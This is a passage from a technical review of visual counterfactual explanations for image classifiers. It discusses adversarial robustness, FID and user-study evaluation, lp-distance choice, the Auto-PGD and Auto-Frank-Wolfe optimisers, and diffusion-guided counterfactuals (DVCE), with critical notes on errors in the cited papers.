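Greater robust accuracy does not guarantee a better score either. The small network trained at 0.5 has a better average (31.7) than GU (34.9), although GU is much larger, used extra data and has 13 points higher robust accuracy. These averages come from two tables, which should be comparable because GU+FT has the same l2-scores in both experiments.

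Boreiko and colleagues thought that the l1-robust network's pictures looked the best of the seven, but its average FID score is no better than that of the network trained at radius 0.1, whose pictures they found inadequate. This result conflicts with their statement that the FID scores support their visual impressions.

The l-infinity network's pictures had visible artefacts, and its average FID is the worst by six points. The likely reason is the shape of the training ball. With a radius of 8/255, an attack may change every value in the image, and the total change can reach an l2-length of 1.7, but no single value can move by more than eight steps out of 255. Training therefore never includes a strong change in a small area. The l2-search can make one, since a budget of 2.5 is enough to switch six values from 0 to 1. The network's robust accuracy was only 7.1 per cent under l1-attacks of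 radius 12, which favour such concentrated changes.

### Fine-tuning for several norms

Training against each norm in turn would take a lot of compute. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) reduce this by starting from a network that is already robust in one norm and training it for about three more passes through the data, using attacks in the two extreme norms, l1 and l-infinity. Each pass takes as much compute as one pass of adversarial training for a single norm.

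A linear classifier shows why the l2-norm can be left out. If its weights are $w$, an attacker can lower the score by at most $\epsilon_1\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ in the l1-ball, by $\epsilon_\infty\lVert w\rVert_1$ in the l-infinity-ball and by $\epsilon_2\lVert w\rVert_2$ in the l2-ball. Because $\lVert w\rVert_2^2\le\lVert w\rVert_1\lVert w\rVert_\infty$, it follows that

$$\epsilon_2\lVert w\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\epsilon_1\lVert w\rVert_\infty\cdot\epsilon_\infty\lVert w\rVert_1}\qquad\text{if}\quad\epsilon_2=\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$$

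The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the other two reductions, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. A linear classifier that withstands both the l1- and l-infinity-attacks therefore withstands the l2-attack. On ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues fine-tuned with an l1-radius of 255, enough to turn 85 black pixels white, and an l-infinity-radius of 4/255. For these values, the formula gives an l2-radius of 2, the radius at which they measured l2-robust accuracy. Deep networks are not linear, but the results are close to what the formula suggests.

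All six ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s. The FIDs are for l2-counterfactuals with a budget of 12.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2-radius 2 | FID from test photographs | FID from outliers | Average FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.0% | 20.0 | 60.3 | 40.1 |
| l2, 3 | 57.9% | 45.7% | 8.4 | 22.8 | 15.6 |
| l2, then several norms | 57.5% | 44.6% | 7.9 | 23.1 | 15.5 |
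| l2, then l1 only | 56.9% | 40.3% | 9.5 | 28.5 | 19.0 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.4% | 18.3% | 9.1 | 34.9 | 22.0 |
| l-infinity, then several norms | 57.6% | 44.5% | 7.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 |

The l-infinity network again did worse than the l2-robust one, but a single pass of multiple-norm fine-tuning closed the gap. The fine-tuning also raised l2-robust accuracy from 18.3 to 44.5 per cent, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points. Fine-tuning for l1 alone made the l2-counterfactuals worse.

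The network that was already l2-robust gained almost nothing from multiple-norm fine-tuning when the search used the l2-distance. With the l1.5-distance, which Boreiko and colleagues prefer for its more localised changes, the average improved from 16.4 to 14.8, and with the l1-distance it improved from 27.6 to 22.6. Fine-tuning for several norms helps most when the search uses a distance to which the network had little robustness. GU is an exception, since its l2-counterfactuals improved too.

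### Other ways to check the pictures

Later researchers have tried to repair FID. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a split version by Jeanneret and colleagues, which compares counterfactuals made from half of the photographs with the untouched other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) also uses a split. Splitting stops a method from scoring well because its pictures match their own originals. But a method that changes nothing still scores well, because the two halves of the collection resemble each other. Starting from outliers addresses that problem more directly.

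Zaher and colleagues also report R-FID, which applies the FID formula to features from a robust network instead of an ordinary one. This should make the score less sensitive to patterns that people cannot see, but it still does not measure whether the target class is visible.

A second classifier can test whether a counterfactual shows the target class. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) used other networks as "oracles" and counted how often they recognised the target class in the pictures. The explained classifiers nearly always assigned the pictures to the target class, but for most combinations of classifier and oracle, the oracle agreed in well under half of the cases. The method was generative, so the pictures could look realistic without showing the intended class. An oracle's disagreement is more informative than its agreement, because invisible patterns sometimes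 fool several networks at once.

People are better judges of what an image shows, and they do not always agree with robust classifiers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labelling an image a lion, for example, and the other a race car. They searched over the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, to keep the images recognisable. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels. Each of the study's four classifiers agreed with the participants' choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 per cent), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them in 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of cases.

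The four scores had to average about 50 per cent, because the two classifiers behind each image always gave opposite answers and each participant therefore agreed with exactly one of them. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the rest, but none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer test. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

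These images are not counterfactuals of photographs, and the search was designed to find problem cases. Reznik and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that worked directly on pixels, as Boreiko and colleagues do. When a robust and an ordinary network classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks classified an image differently, the image was often unrecognisable. Robustness brings a network's classifications closer to people's, but a search can still find images on which they differ.

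### The cost in accuracy

Robustness seemed to reduce accuracy greatly in the ImageNet networks of 2022. The l2-robust ResNet-50 classified 57.9 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 76.0 per cent for the ordinary one. Anyone who deployed the robust network for its explanations would have accepted about 75 per cent more errors.

The gap has since narrowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracies of all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with those of ordinary models. The average accuracy of the robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024, the year of the newest entry.

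| Dataset and attack | Average gap to an ordinary network of the same or similar architecture | Most robust model: accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, l2, 0.5 | 3.5 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 17.5 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

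For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture for comparison because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same one. With exact matches only, the accuracy gap on CIFAR100 shrinks to 14.0 points. The gap widens if robust models are compared with the best ordinary model of any kind, and is then 12.2 points for the most robust ImageNet model. Robustness reduces accuracy least on CIFAR10 with l2-attacks. Most of the counterfactual experiments use this setting, so they understate the loss of accuracy on harder data.

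Among robust CIFAR10 classifiers for l-infinity attacks, MixedNUTS comes closest to the accuracy of the best ordinary model, with a gap of 4.3 points. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. This may make it a poor choice for explanations, because the ordinary part could bring the invisible features back.

Larger models and more data have further reduced the accuracy lost to robustness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To limit computation, they used small images and two-step attacks for most of the training, and full resolution and three-step attacks only for a short final phase. The network reached 83.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0 per cent robust accuracy in an l-infinity-ball of radius 4/255. It is more accurate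 than the ordinary ResNet-50 of the 2022 comparison, but 7 points below the best ordinary model in Bunzel's survey. It took about 15 times the computation of the previous record holder.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, raised robust accuracy on ImageNet slightly, to 71.5 per cent, using synthetic images. However, according to *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), synthetic training images can closely resemble the test images, and training on only the 1 per cent most similar to the test images can give about as much robustness as training on all of them. The benchmark scores may therefore overstate how robust these networks are on new photographs.

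Wang and colleagues trained their network only against l-infinity attacks, yet its l2-robust accuracy at radius 2 was 70.4 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for the l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 of Boreiko and colleagues. The poor counterfactuals from l-infinity training may therefore be a weakness of small networks and small datasets, but this is a guess, because Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy. Among networks whose counterfactuals researchers have examined, those that Yin and colleagues trained with dual adversarial training allow a more direct comparison with the l2-robust ResNet-50. Their best ImageNet network classified 75.8 per cent of test images correctly, almost exactly as many as the ordinary ResNet-50.

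## Choosing the distance and solving the optimisation

Once a robust classifier is available, computing a VCE still requires choosing a distance to measure the budget and an algorithm to search within it.

### Auto-PGD

Projected gradient descent, the attack behind adversarial training, can also compute VCEs, but somebody has to choose its step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the attack soon stops making progress, so that most of the later iterations are wasted. Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it goes. Boreiko and colleagues use it for l2-counterfactuals, where one iteration looks like this:

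$$z^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^k+\eta\,\frac{g^k}{\lVert g^k\rVert_2}\Big),\qquad x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^k+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\Big)$$

Here $g^k$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the target confidence at the current image $x^k$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ is the same as in adversarial training, with the budget as the radius. The second formula adds momentum, so the image moves by three quarters of the new step plus a quarter of its previous move.

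The step size starts at twice the budget, which is the full width of the ball. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the confidence, or if neither the step size nor the best confidence has changed since then. After each halving, the search returns to the best image found so far. With 75 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 17, 31, 43, 53, 60, 66 and 70, so the search first explores with large steps, then refines its best result with smaller ones.

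The user chooses only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of the attack on 43 networks trained against l-infinity attacks, using the usual logarithmic loss. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them. For counterfactuals, Boreiko and colleagues run 75 iterations from each of five random starting points and keep the image with the highest confidence.

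### How the distance shapes the change

For a small enough step, the log confidence is roughly linear in the pixel values. If its gradient is $w$, the best change $\delta$ within the budget maximises $\langle w,\delta\rangle$, the sum of the products $w_i\delta_i$. For $p>1$, and ignoring the limits on pixel values for now, the solution is

$$\delta_i=c\,|w_i|^{\frac{1}{p-1}}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

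where $c$ is the number that makes the change use the whole budget. The exponent is 1 for the l2-distance and 2 for the l1.5-distance. Suppose an image had only three values, with a gradient of (1, 0.5, 0.1) and a budget of 1:

| Distance | Ratio of the changes | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 : 0 : 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| l1.5 | 1 : 0.25 : 0.01 | 0.924, 0.231, 0.009 |
| l2 | 1 : 0.5 : 0.1 | 0.891, 0.445, 0.089 |
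| l-infinity | 1 : 1 : 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The formula also gives the total change in a finished counterfactual, with the gradient taken at the final image, if the search has converged and used up its budget. The pattern is therefore a property of the distance, whichever search algorithm is used.

This explains why l2-counterfactuals alter the background. Suppose an object fills a fifth of the image and each of its pixel values has a gradient of 1, while each background value has a gradient of 0.1. Under the l2-distance, 29 per cent of the total change falls on the background, although it produces less than 4 per cent of the predicted rise in log confidence. Under the l1.5-distance, the background receives 4 per cent of the change. Every value with a nonzero gradient still changes, so the l1.5-change is not strictly sparse, but most of these changes are too small to see.

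With the l1-distance and no pixel limits, the best step instead uses the whole budget on the one value with the largest gradient. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that when every value must stay between 0 and 1, the best step changes the values in order of gradient size, largest first, and pushes each one to its limit until the budget runs out. If the three values above start at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, an l1-budget of 1 raises the first by 0.4 to its limit, uses the remaining 0.6 on the second, and leaves the third unchanged.

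In a photograph, pushing one of a pixel's three colour values to 0 or 1 often gives the pixel a garish colour. Croce and Hein calculated that, for random pixel values, a step that pushes values to these limits changes somewhat more than two values per unit of l1-budget. Boreiko and colleagues use a budget of 400 for ImageNet, so such a step would change a little over 800 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image. When they used this budget to turn a tiger beetle into a dung beetle, the resulting image contained isolated pixels in unnatural colours.

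Boreiko and colleagues settled on the l1.5-distance as a compromise. The three budgets they use for ImageNet show how differently the distances treat faint and strong changes:

| Distance | Budget | Change per value if spread evenly (steps out of 255) | Number of values that could switch from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 400 | 0.7 | 400 |
| l1.5 | 50 | 4.5 | 353 |
| l2 | 12 | 7.9 | 144 |

There is no theoretical reason to prefer p = 1.5, and the comparisons cover only p = 1, 1.5 and 2. Setting p = 1.25 would raise the exponent to 4 and give changes in the ratio 1 : 0.06 : 0.0001, which is already close to the l1 pattern.

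### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

Whenever a step of Auto-PGD leaves the ball, the algorithm has to project back to the nearest permitted image. This projection has a simple formula for the l2- and l-infinity-balls and a fast algorithm for the l1-ball. Boreiko and colleagues had no efficient projection for the l1.5-ball, so they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe, their version of the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection because it never leaves the permitted set.

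Each iteration begins with the gradient $w$ of the log confidence at the current image $x^k$. The algorithm then treats the log confidence as exactly linear and finds the best image in the whole permitted set:

$$s^k=x+\delta^*,\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\langle w,\delta\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon,\;\;x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

The change $\delta$ starts from the original image $x$, not from $x^k$. The linear approximation may be poor far from $x^k$, so the algorithm uses $s^k$ only to set the direction of its step.

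Boreiko and colleagues prove that this subproblem has an explicit solution for every $p>1$:

$$\delta_i^*=\min\Big\{r_i,\;\Big(\frac{|w_i|}{p\,\mu}\Big)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}\Big\}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

The number $r_i$ is how far value $i$ can move, which is $1-x_i$ if the gradient points towards an increase and $x_i$ if it points towards a decrease. Apart from this cap, the formula is the same as before, with $\mu$ setting the overall scale. Lowering $\mu$ enlarges each change until it reaches its cap. The algorithm sorts the values of $\mu$ at which the changes reach their caps, finds the two between which the budget is exactly used up, and computes $\mu$ from a formula that holds between them. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of pixel values.

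With the same three values (0.6, 0.1 and 0.5), a gradient of (1, 0.5, 0.1) and an l1.5-budget of 1, the first value would rise by 0.924 if the values were unbounded. Because it cannot exceed 1, it rises by only 0.4, and the remaining budget goes to the other two. The solution is a change of (0.4, 0.819, 0.033).

Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks solved the subproblem without the pixel limits and clipped the result afterwards. In the example, that gives the change (0.4, 0.231, 0.009), which has an l1.5-length of only 0.51. Nearly half the budget goes unused, and the predicted rise in log confidence is 0.52 instead of 0.81. On real networks, Boreiko and colleagues found the exact solution consistently but only slightly better. Photographs have far more than three values, and a typical step probably pushes only a few of them to their limits, which would explain the small difference.

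The next image is a weighted average of the current one and the solution:

$$x^{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,x^k+\gamma_k\,s^k$$

The ball and the range of valid pixel values are both convex, so every image on the straight line between two permitted images is also permitted. The average therefore stays within the budget as long as $\gamma_k$ is between 0 and 1.

The remaining task is to choose $\gamma_k$. Earlier attacks kept it constant or reduced it on a fixed schedule that needed tuning for each classifier. Auto-Frank-Wolfe reduces it roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the iteration number, and multiplies it by a factor $M$ that starts at 2. At the checkpoints it applies Auto-PGD's two tests for lack of progress. If either is met, it reduces $M$ by a quarter and resumes from the best image so far. The paper gives two slightly different formulas for $\gamma_k$, which matters for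 reimplementation. The appendix has $\gamma_k=M/\sqrt{k+2}$, which is 1.41 in the first iteration and would overshoot the permitted set. The formula in the main text never exceeds 1.

Boreiko and colleagues compared Auto-Frank-Wolfe with many fixed schedules in an l1.5-ball of radius 50. Auto-Frank-Wolfe reached the highest target confidence with 75 iterations, the number they use for their counterfactuals, and the second highest with 25 and 125.

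### Evidence for the l1.5-distance

To measure where the changes fall, Boreiko and colleagues used ImageNet-S, which marks the object's pixels in ImageNet photographs. They chose 2,048 pictures with a single connected object and computed the average distance, in pixels, from the changes to the object, weighted by the size of each change. When they turned a Samoyed dog into a Pomeranian, this distance was 77.8 pixels for l2, 2.9 for l1.5 and 0.04 for l1. However, the l1 image reached a confidence of only 33 per cent, compared with 94 for l1.5 and 99 for l2.

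The Samoyed example makes l2 look worse than it usually is. Over all 2,048 pictures, the l2-changes were 14.4 pixels from the object on average, and 57 per cent of the change lay on it. Intersection over union compares the object's pixels with the most strongly changed pixels that together account for 95 per cent of the change. It divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.38 for l1.5, only slightly better than 0.35 for l2, and 0.05 for l1, which changes too few pixels to cover an object.

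All these measures give better scores to changes on the object, so a faithful counterfactual scores badly if the classifier relies on the background. The l1.5-distance could even hide this reliance if the evidence is weak at each pixel but spread over a wide area, because squaring the gradients suppresses such evidence. Comparing the l1.5- and l2-counterfactuals of the same photograph is an easy precaution.

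Boreiko and colleagues also asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals made from an ImageNet network robust to multiple norms. For each of 94 images, the participants saw the l1, l1.5 and l2 versions and marked which, if any, were realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which showed subtle yet understandable changes.

| Distance | Judged realistic | Judged meaningful | Judged subtle |
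|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| l1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| l2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

Another version of the paper gives higher percentages for a study of the same size, for example 49.4 per cent for the realism of l1.5 and 43.8 per cent for l2. The three distances rank in the same order on every question.

The l1-distance clearly did worst. Participants saw no real difference in meaningfulness between the other two, but preferred l1.5 for subtlety and, less strongly, for realism. If everyone judged every image, each percentage is based on 1,692 answers. Treating these as independent gives p-values of about 0.00001 for the difference in subtlety, 0.008 for realism and 0.6 for meaningfulness. But answers from the same person, or about the same image, tend to be similar, and 18 people are too few to show how much judgements vary between people. Machine-learning researchers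 may also be unusually good at spotting artefacts. The study did not test whether the pictures helped anyone predict what the classifier would do, as Mertes and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

Even with the preferred distance, participants called fewer than two in five of the images realistic. Augustin and colleagues, from the same group, later gave unrealistic artefacts as one reason for developing their diffusion method.

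FID separates l1.5 from l2 even less. For the network in the user study, the average FID for l1.5 is less than a point better than for l2, and l1 is well behind both. For the corresponding CIFAR10 network, GU+FT, two tables in the paper give different l1.5-scores, 26.3 and 28.8, and the l2-score of 26.7 falls between them. There is a strong case against l1. The reason to prefer l1.5 to l2 is that its changes are tidier and easier to take in, but l2 remains a reasonable choice.

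### Penalising scattered changes directly

An lp-distance takes no account of where the changed pixels are, so moving them around the picture leaves the distance the same. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, add a penalty that depends on their position. Their method first turns the size of each change into a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for any substantial change. It then multiplies these numbers for pairs of pixels and adds up the products, giving each pair the weight

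$$W_{ij}=1-\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert_2^2}{8}\Big)$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the positions of the two pixels. Changing two adjacent pixels costs 0.12, while changing two that are ten pixels apart costs almost 1, so a compact patch is much cheaper than the same number of scattered dots. For colour photographs, Kuriabov and colleagues use a different penalty that makes changes cheaper near the edges of objects. Both versions also penalise the squared l2-distance. After the search, the method undoes all changes below a threshold of at most 10 steps out of 255, choosing the highest threshold at which the classifier still predicts the target class.

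Kuriabov and colleagues tested the photographic version on 50 misclassified pictures of flowers, searching for changes that would correct the label. It changed far fewer pixels than CEM, an earlier method with an ordinary sparsity penalty, at a similar l2-distance. Its changes were also closer to edges, but its own penalty rewards that, so the result is little evidence of whether the changes made sense to viewers, and the researchers did not ask any.

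Kuriabov and colleagues used ordinary networks, and compact changes do not prevent adversarial examples. In a separate test on 100 handwritten digits, they searched for changes that would make a small convolutional network predict each wrong class while keeping the combined penalty within a fixed limit. At the smallest of three limits, the search succeeded for about 31 per cent of the possible combinations of image and wrong class. At the largest, it succeeded for practically all of them, but for only 3 per cent when the classifier was a random forest, which is built from many decision trees. The network's high rate suggests that it often switched to a digit that a person would not see. The penalty might be more useful with a robust network, but they did not try one.

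### How large a budget?

Boreiko and colleagues chose budgets at which the classifier usually becomes confident and the changes are visible. The ImageNet budgets are the three in the table above, and the CIFAR10 budgets are 20 for l1, 6 for l1.5 and 2.5 for l2. On ImageNet, the l1.5-counterfactuals had an average l2-length of 11.0, close to the l2-budget of 12, so their greater subtlety is not simply due to a smaller budget.

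No single budget suits every picture. Boreiko and colleagues show a photograph of a coral reef that their network misclassified as a Gila monster, a kind of lizard. With "valley" as the target, the confidence was 79 per cent at an l1.5-budget of 50, 94 at 75 and 98 at 100. With "volcano", it was 91 per cent at 50 and 100 at 75. Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 nearly triples the number of values that could switch from 0 to 1, from 353 to 1,000.

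Even a budget of 100 was not enough to turn a soccer ball into a tennis ball. The confidence stayed below 80 per cent, while successful counterfactuals on this network typically reach 97 per cent or more. The soccer ball is mostly pure black and pure white, so making it yellow requires a large change to at least one colour value in nearly every pixel. A ball that fills a tenth of the picture has about 5,000 pixels, and the budget allowed one value in each of them to shift by only 0.34.

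To avoid unreachable targets on ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues use WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to choose the target from a small group of related classes. For example, the target for a cougar can be a cheetah. Distant targets are easier to reach on CIFAR10, where the images are so small that the allowed change is enough to turn a deer into a bird or a ship into a cat.

Failures can also be subtler. When the target for an image of a flagpole in front of a lighthouse and the sea was "crutch", the search painted a faint crutch over the flagpole because the scene had no natural place for one. When the target for an image of a compass was "digital watch", the budget was too small to replace the compass, but the search added digits that blended in well. The result fails as an image of a watch, but it clearly shows that the network associates digits with watches.

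Boreiko and colleagues attribute meaningless counterfactuals to a budget that is too small or to a classifier that has learned the wrong features, and write that these limitations "just reflect that our classifiers are not yet perfect". This goes too far, because the user chooses the budget, and a search that gets stuck in a poor local maximum is also not evidence about the classifier.

The classifier's confidence in the target class helps to show why a counterfactual has failed. If it is high but the picture shows nothing of the target class, the classifier is at fault. If it is low, the first thing to try is a larger budget, then more starting points or another algorithm. For l2, Boreiko and colleagues ran both Auto-PGD and Auto-Frank-Wolfe on 10,000 images and found similar final confidences, slightly higher with Auto-PGD. Two quite different algorithms would be unlikely to agree so well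 if either often got stuck, so a low confidence with l2 more probably means that the budget is too small. For l1.5, they had no projection and so could not run Auto-PGD for comparison, which makes the optimiser harder to rule out.

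## Explaining an ordinary classifier with the help of a robust one

The searches described so far need a robust classifier, but the most accurate classifiers are ordinary ones. To explain an ordinary classifier, a developer can use a second, robust one to guide the search towards changes that people can see. The ordinary classifier must still assign the finished image to the target class.

In 2022, Augustin and colleagues used a robust classifier to help explain an ordinary one. Their method, Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), combines the gradients of the two networks. In January 2026, Zaher and colleagues instead used a robust network to measure how far an image differs from the original. Both methods also use a generative model to produce the image.

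### Diffusion with a classifier as guide

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. For training, one takes an image $x_0$, picks a time step $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes the image with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from $x_t$ and $t$. To generate an image, the algorithm starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it draws a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu_\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta$ come from the network.

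Classifier guidance shifts the mean of each step in the direction that raises the confidence in a target class $c$:

$$\mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\hat p_c$$

Augustin and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels, so all information about the target class has to come from the classifiers.

Most classifiers have never seen half-noised images, and their confidences on $x_t$ would mean little. DVCE therefore gives the classifier an estimate of the clean image, which comes from solving the mixing formula for $x_0$ with the predicted noise in place of the true noise:

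$$f_{\mathrm{dn}}(x_t,t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

For example, with $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}=0.8$, a pixel value of 0.6 and noise of 0.5 give a noisy value of 0.78. If the network predicts noise of 0.4, the estimate of the original pixel is 0.675, which is 0.075 too high. At a noisier step with $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}=0.2$, the same error in the predicted noise would make the estimate 0.49 too high. The classifier's guidance is therefore least reliable when the most noise remains.

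### Staying close to the photograph

Guidance alone would produce an image of the target class unrelated to the original photograph $x$. One way DVCE keeps the image close to the photograph is by starting the process halfway. With $T=200$, it adds the noise of step 100 to the photograph and then removes it under guidance, so the coarse layout survives. Starting at step 50 preserves more of the photograph but leaves less room for change. When Augustin and colleagues turned a Siamese cat into an Egyptian cat, confidence in the target class reached 76 per cent from step 50 and 99 per cent from step 100.

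The guidance also includes a term that pulls the image back towards the photograph in l1-distance:

$$g=0.1\,\frac{\nabla\log\hat p_c}{\lVert\nabla\log\hat p_c\rVert_2}-0.15\,\frac{\nabla d}{\lVert\nabla d\rVert_2},\qquad \mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\lVert\mu_\theta\rVert_2\;g$$

Here $d$ is the l1-distance between $x$ and the estimated clean image. Dividing each gradient by its length removes differences in scale between images and between classifiers, so the weights 0.1 and 0.15 can stay the same for all of them. Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method that Augustin and colleagues adapted for comparison, does not normalise its gradients this way. They tried it on three photographs with six pairs of weights, and a different pair gave the highest confidence for each photograph.

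The classifier can still influence the image when the distance has the larger weight, because its gradient is usually concentrated, while the l1-term pulls about equally hard on every value that differs from the original. If the classifier's gradient is spread evenly over fewer than 44 per cent of the values, it outweighs the distance term on those values, and the distance term prevails on the rest. This calculation ignores the denoising network's effect on both gradients, but it explains how DVCE can change an object and leave most of the background alone.

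### The cone projection

When an ordinary classifier guides a diffusion model, the result usually shows no visible change, even though one might expect the diffusion model to remove adversarial noise and leave only meaningful changes. Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a picture of a ladybug into one of a weevil using a Swin transformer, an accurate ordinary network, as the guide. The network was 99 per cent confident in "weevil", but the picture had hardly changed.

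Their remedy combines two gradients. Let $v$ be the gradient of the ordinary classifier's log confidence in the target class, and $w$ the helper's gradient for the same class. The cone of angle $\alpha$ around $v$ contains every direction within that angle of $v$. If $w$ lies inside the cone, DVCE uses it unchanged. If not, DVCE replaces it with

$$P(w)=\langle u,w\rangle\,u,\qquad u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert_2}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert_2}$$

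where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. The unit vector $u$ lies on the edge of the cone, on the side facing $w$.

Suppose the ordinary gradient $v$ is $(1,\,0)$ and the robust gradient $w$ is $(0.5,\,0.866)$, 60 degrees away. With $\alpha=30$ degrees, $u$ is $(0.866,\,0.5)$. Multiplying $u$ by its inner product with $w$, which is 0.866, gives $(0.75,\,0.433)$. A small step in this direction raises the ordinary classifier's confidence because the direction's inner product with $v$ is positive (0.75).

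With the formula as printed, this does not hold when the angle $\theta$ between the gradients exceeds $90°+\alpha$, or 120 degrees here, although Augustin and colleagues state that it holds for every pair of gradients as long as $\alpha$ is below 90 degrees. The multiple $\langle u,w\rangle$ equals $\lVert w\rVert_2\cos(\theta-\alpha)$, which is negative at such angles. For example, a robust gradient of $(-0.866,\,0.5)$, 150 degrees from the ordinary one, gives $(-0.433,\,-0.25)$, and a step in that direction lowers the ordinary classifier's confidence. Because DVCE then scales the result to a fixed length, even a tiny vector in the wrong direction becomes a full step.

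The paper also warns that the projected direction may lower the helper's confidence. For small steps, the printed formula rules this out, because the inner product of $P(w)$ with $w$ is $\langle u,w\rangle^2$, which cannot be negative. The formula therefore protects the helper's confidence instead of the ordinary classifier's. Using $u$ itself instead of a multiple of it would make the original claim true. Anyone who reuses the code should check which version it contains.

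The error probably matters little in practice. The images have 196,608 values, and two unrelated directions in so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. An angle above 120 degrees would require a strong, systematic conflict between the two networks.

If the gradients are perpendicular, the scaled result is 0.866 times the ordinary direction plus 0.5 times the robust one. The ordinary part alone guarantees that the ordinary classifier's confidence rises, even if that classifier doesn't respond to anything the robust one adds. This guaranteed rise is therefore weak evidence that the visible changes affect the ordinary classifier.

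A wider cone gives the robust classifier more influence. When the two gradients are perpendicular, the robust classifier's gradient has a weight of 0.26 at 15 degrees, 0.5 at 30 and 0.77 at 50. Augustin and colleagues tested angles from 1 to 50 degrees on seven photographs with ConvNeXt, another ordinary network. Up to 15 degrees, the resulting pictures often showed no features of the target class. From 30 degrees on, all of them showed such features, so they chose 30 to stay as close as possible to the gradient of the network they wanted to explain.

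### How good are the pictures?

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with Blended Diffusion and with the l1.5-counterfactuals of Boreiko and colleagues. To avoid rewarding methods for leaving photographs unchanged, they divided the ImageNet classes into two halves, gave each photograph a related target class from the other half, and computed the FID between the counterfactuals and training images from the half that contained the targets. Unaltered photographs have an FID of 41.5 under this procedure.

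Twenty machine-learning researchers who did not work on counterfactuals also judged the results for 44 pairs of photograph and target class, answering the same three questions as in the user study by Boreiko and colleagues.

| | DVCE | l1.5-VCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence in the target class | 93.2% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Average FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Average l1-distance | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
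| Average l1.5-distance | 293 | 139 | 722 |
| Average l2-distance | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| Judged meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Judged subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

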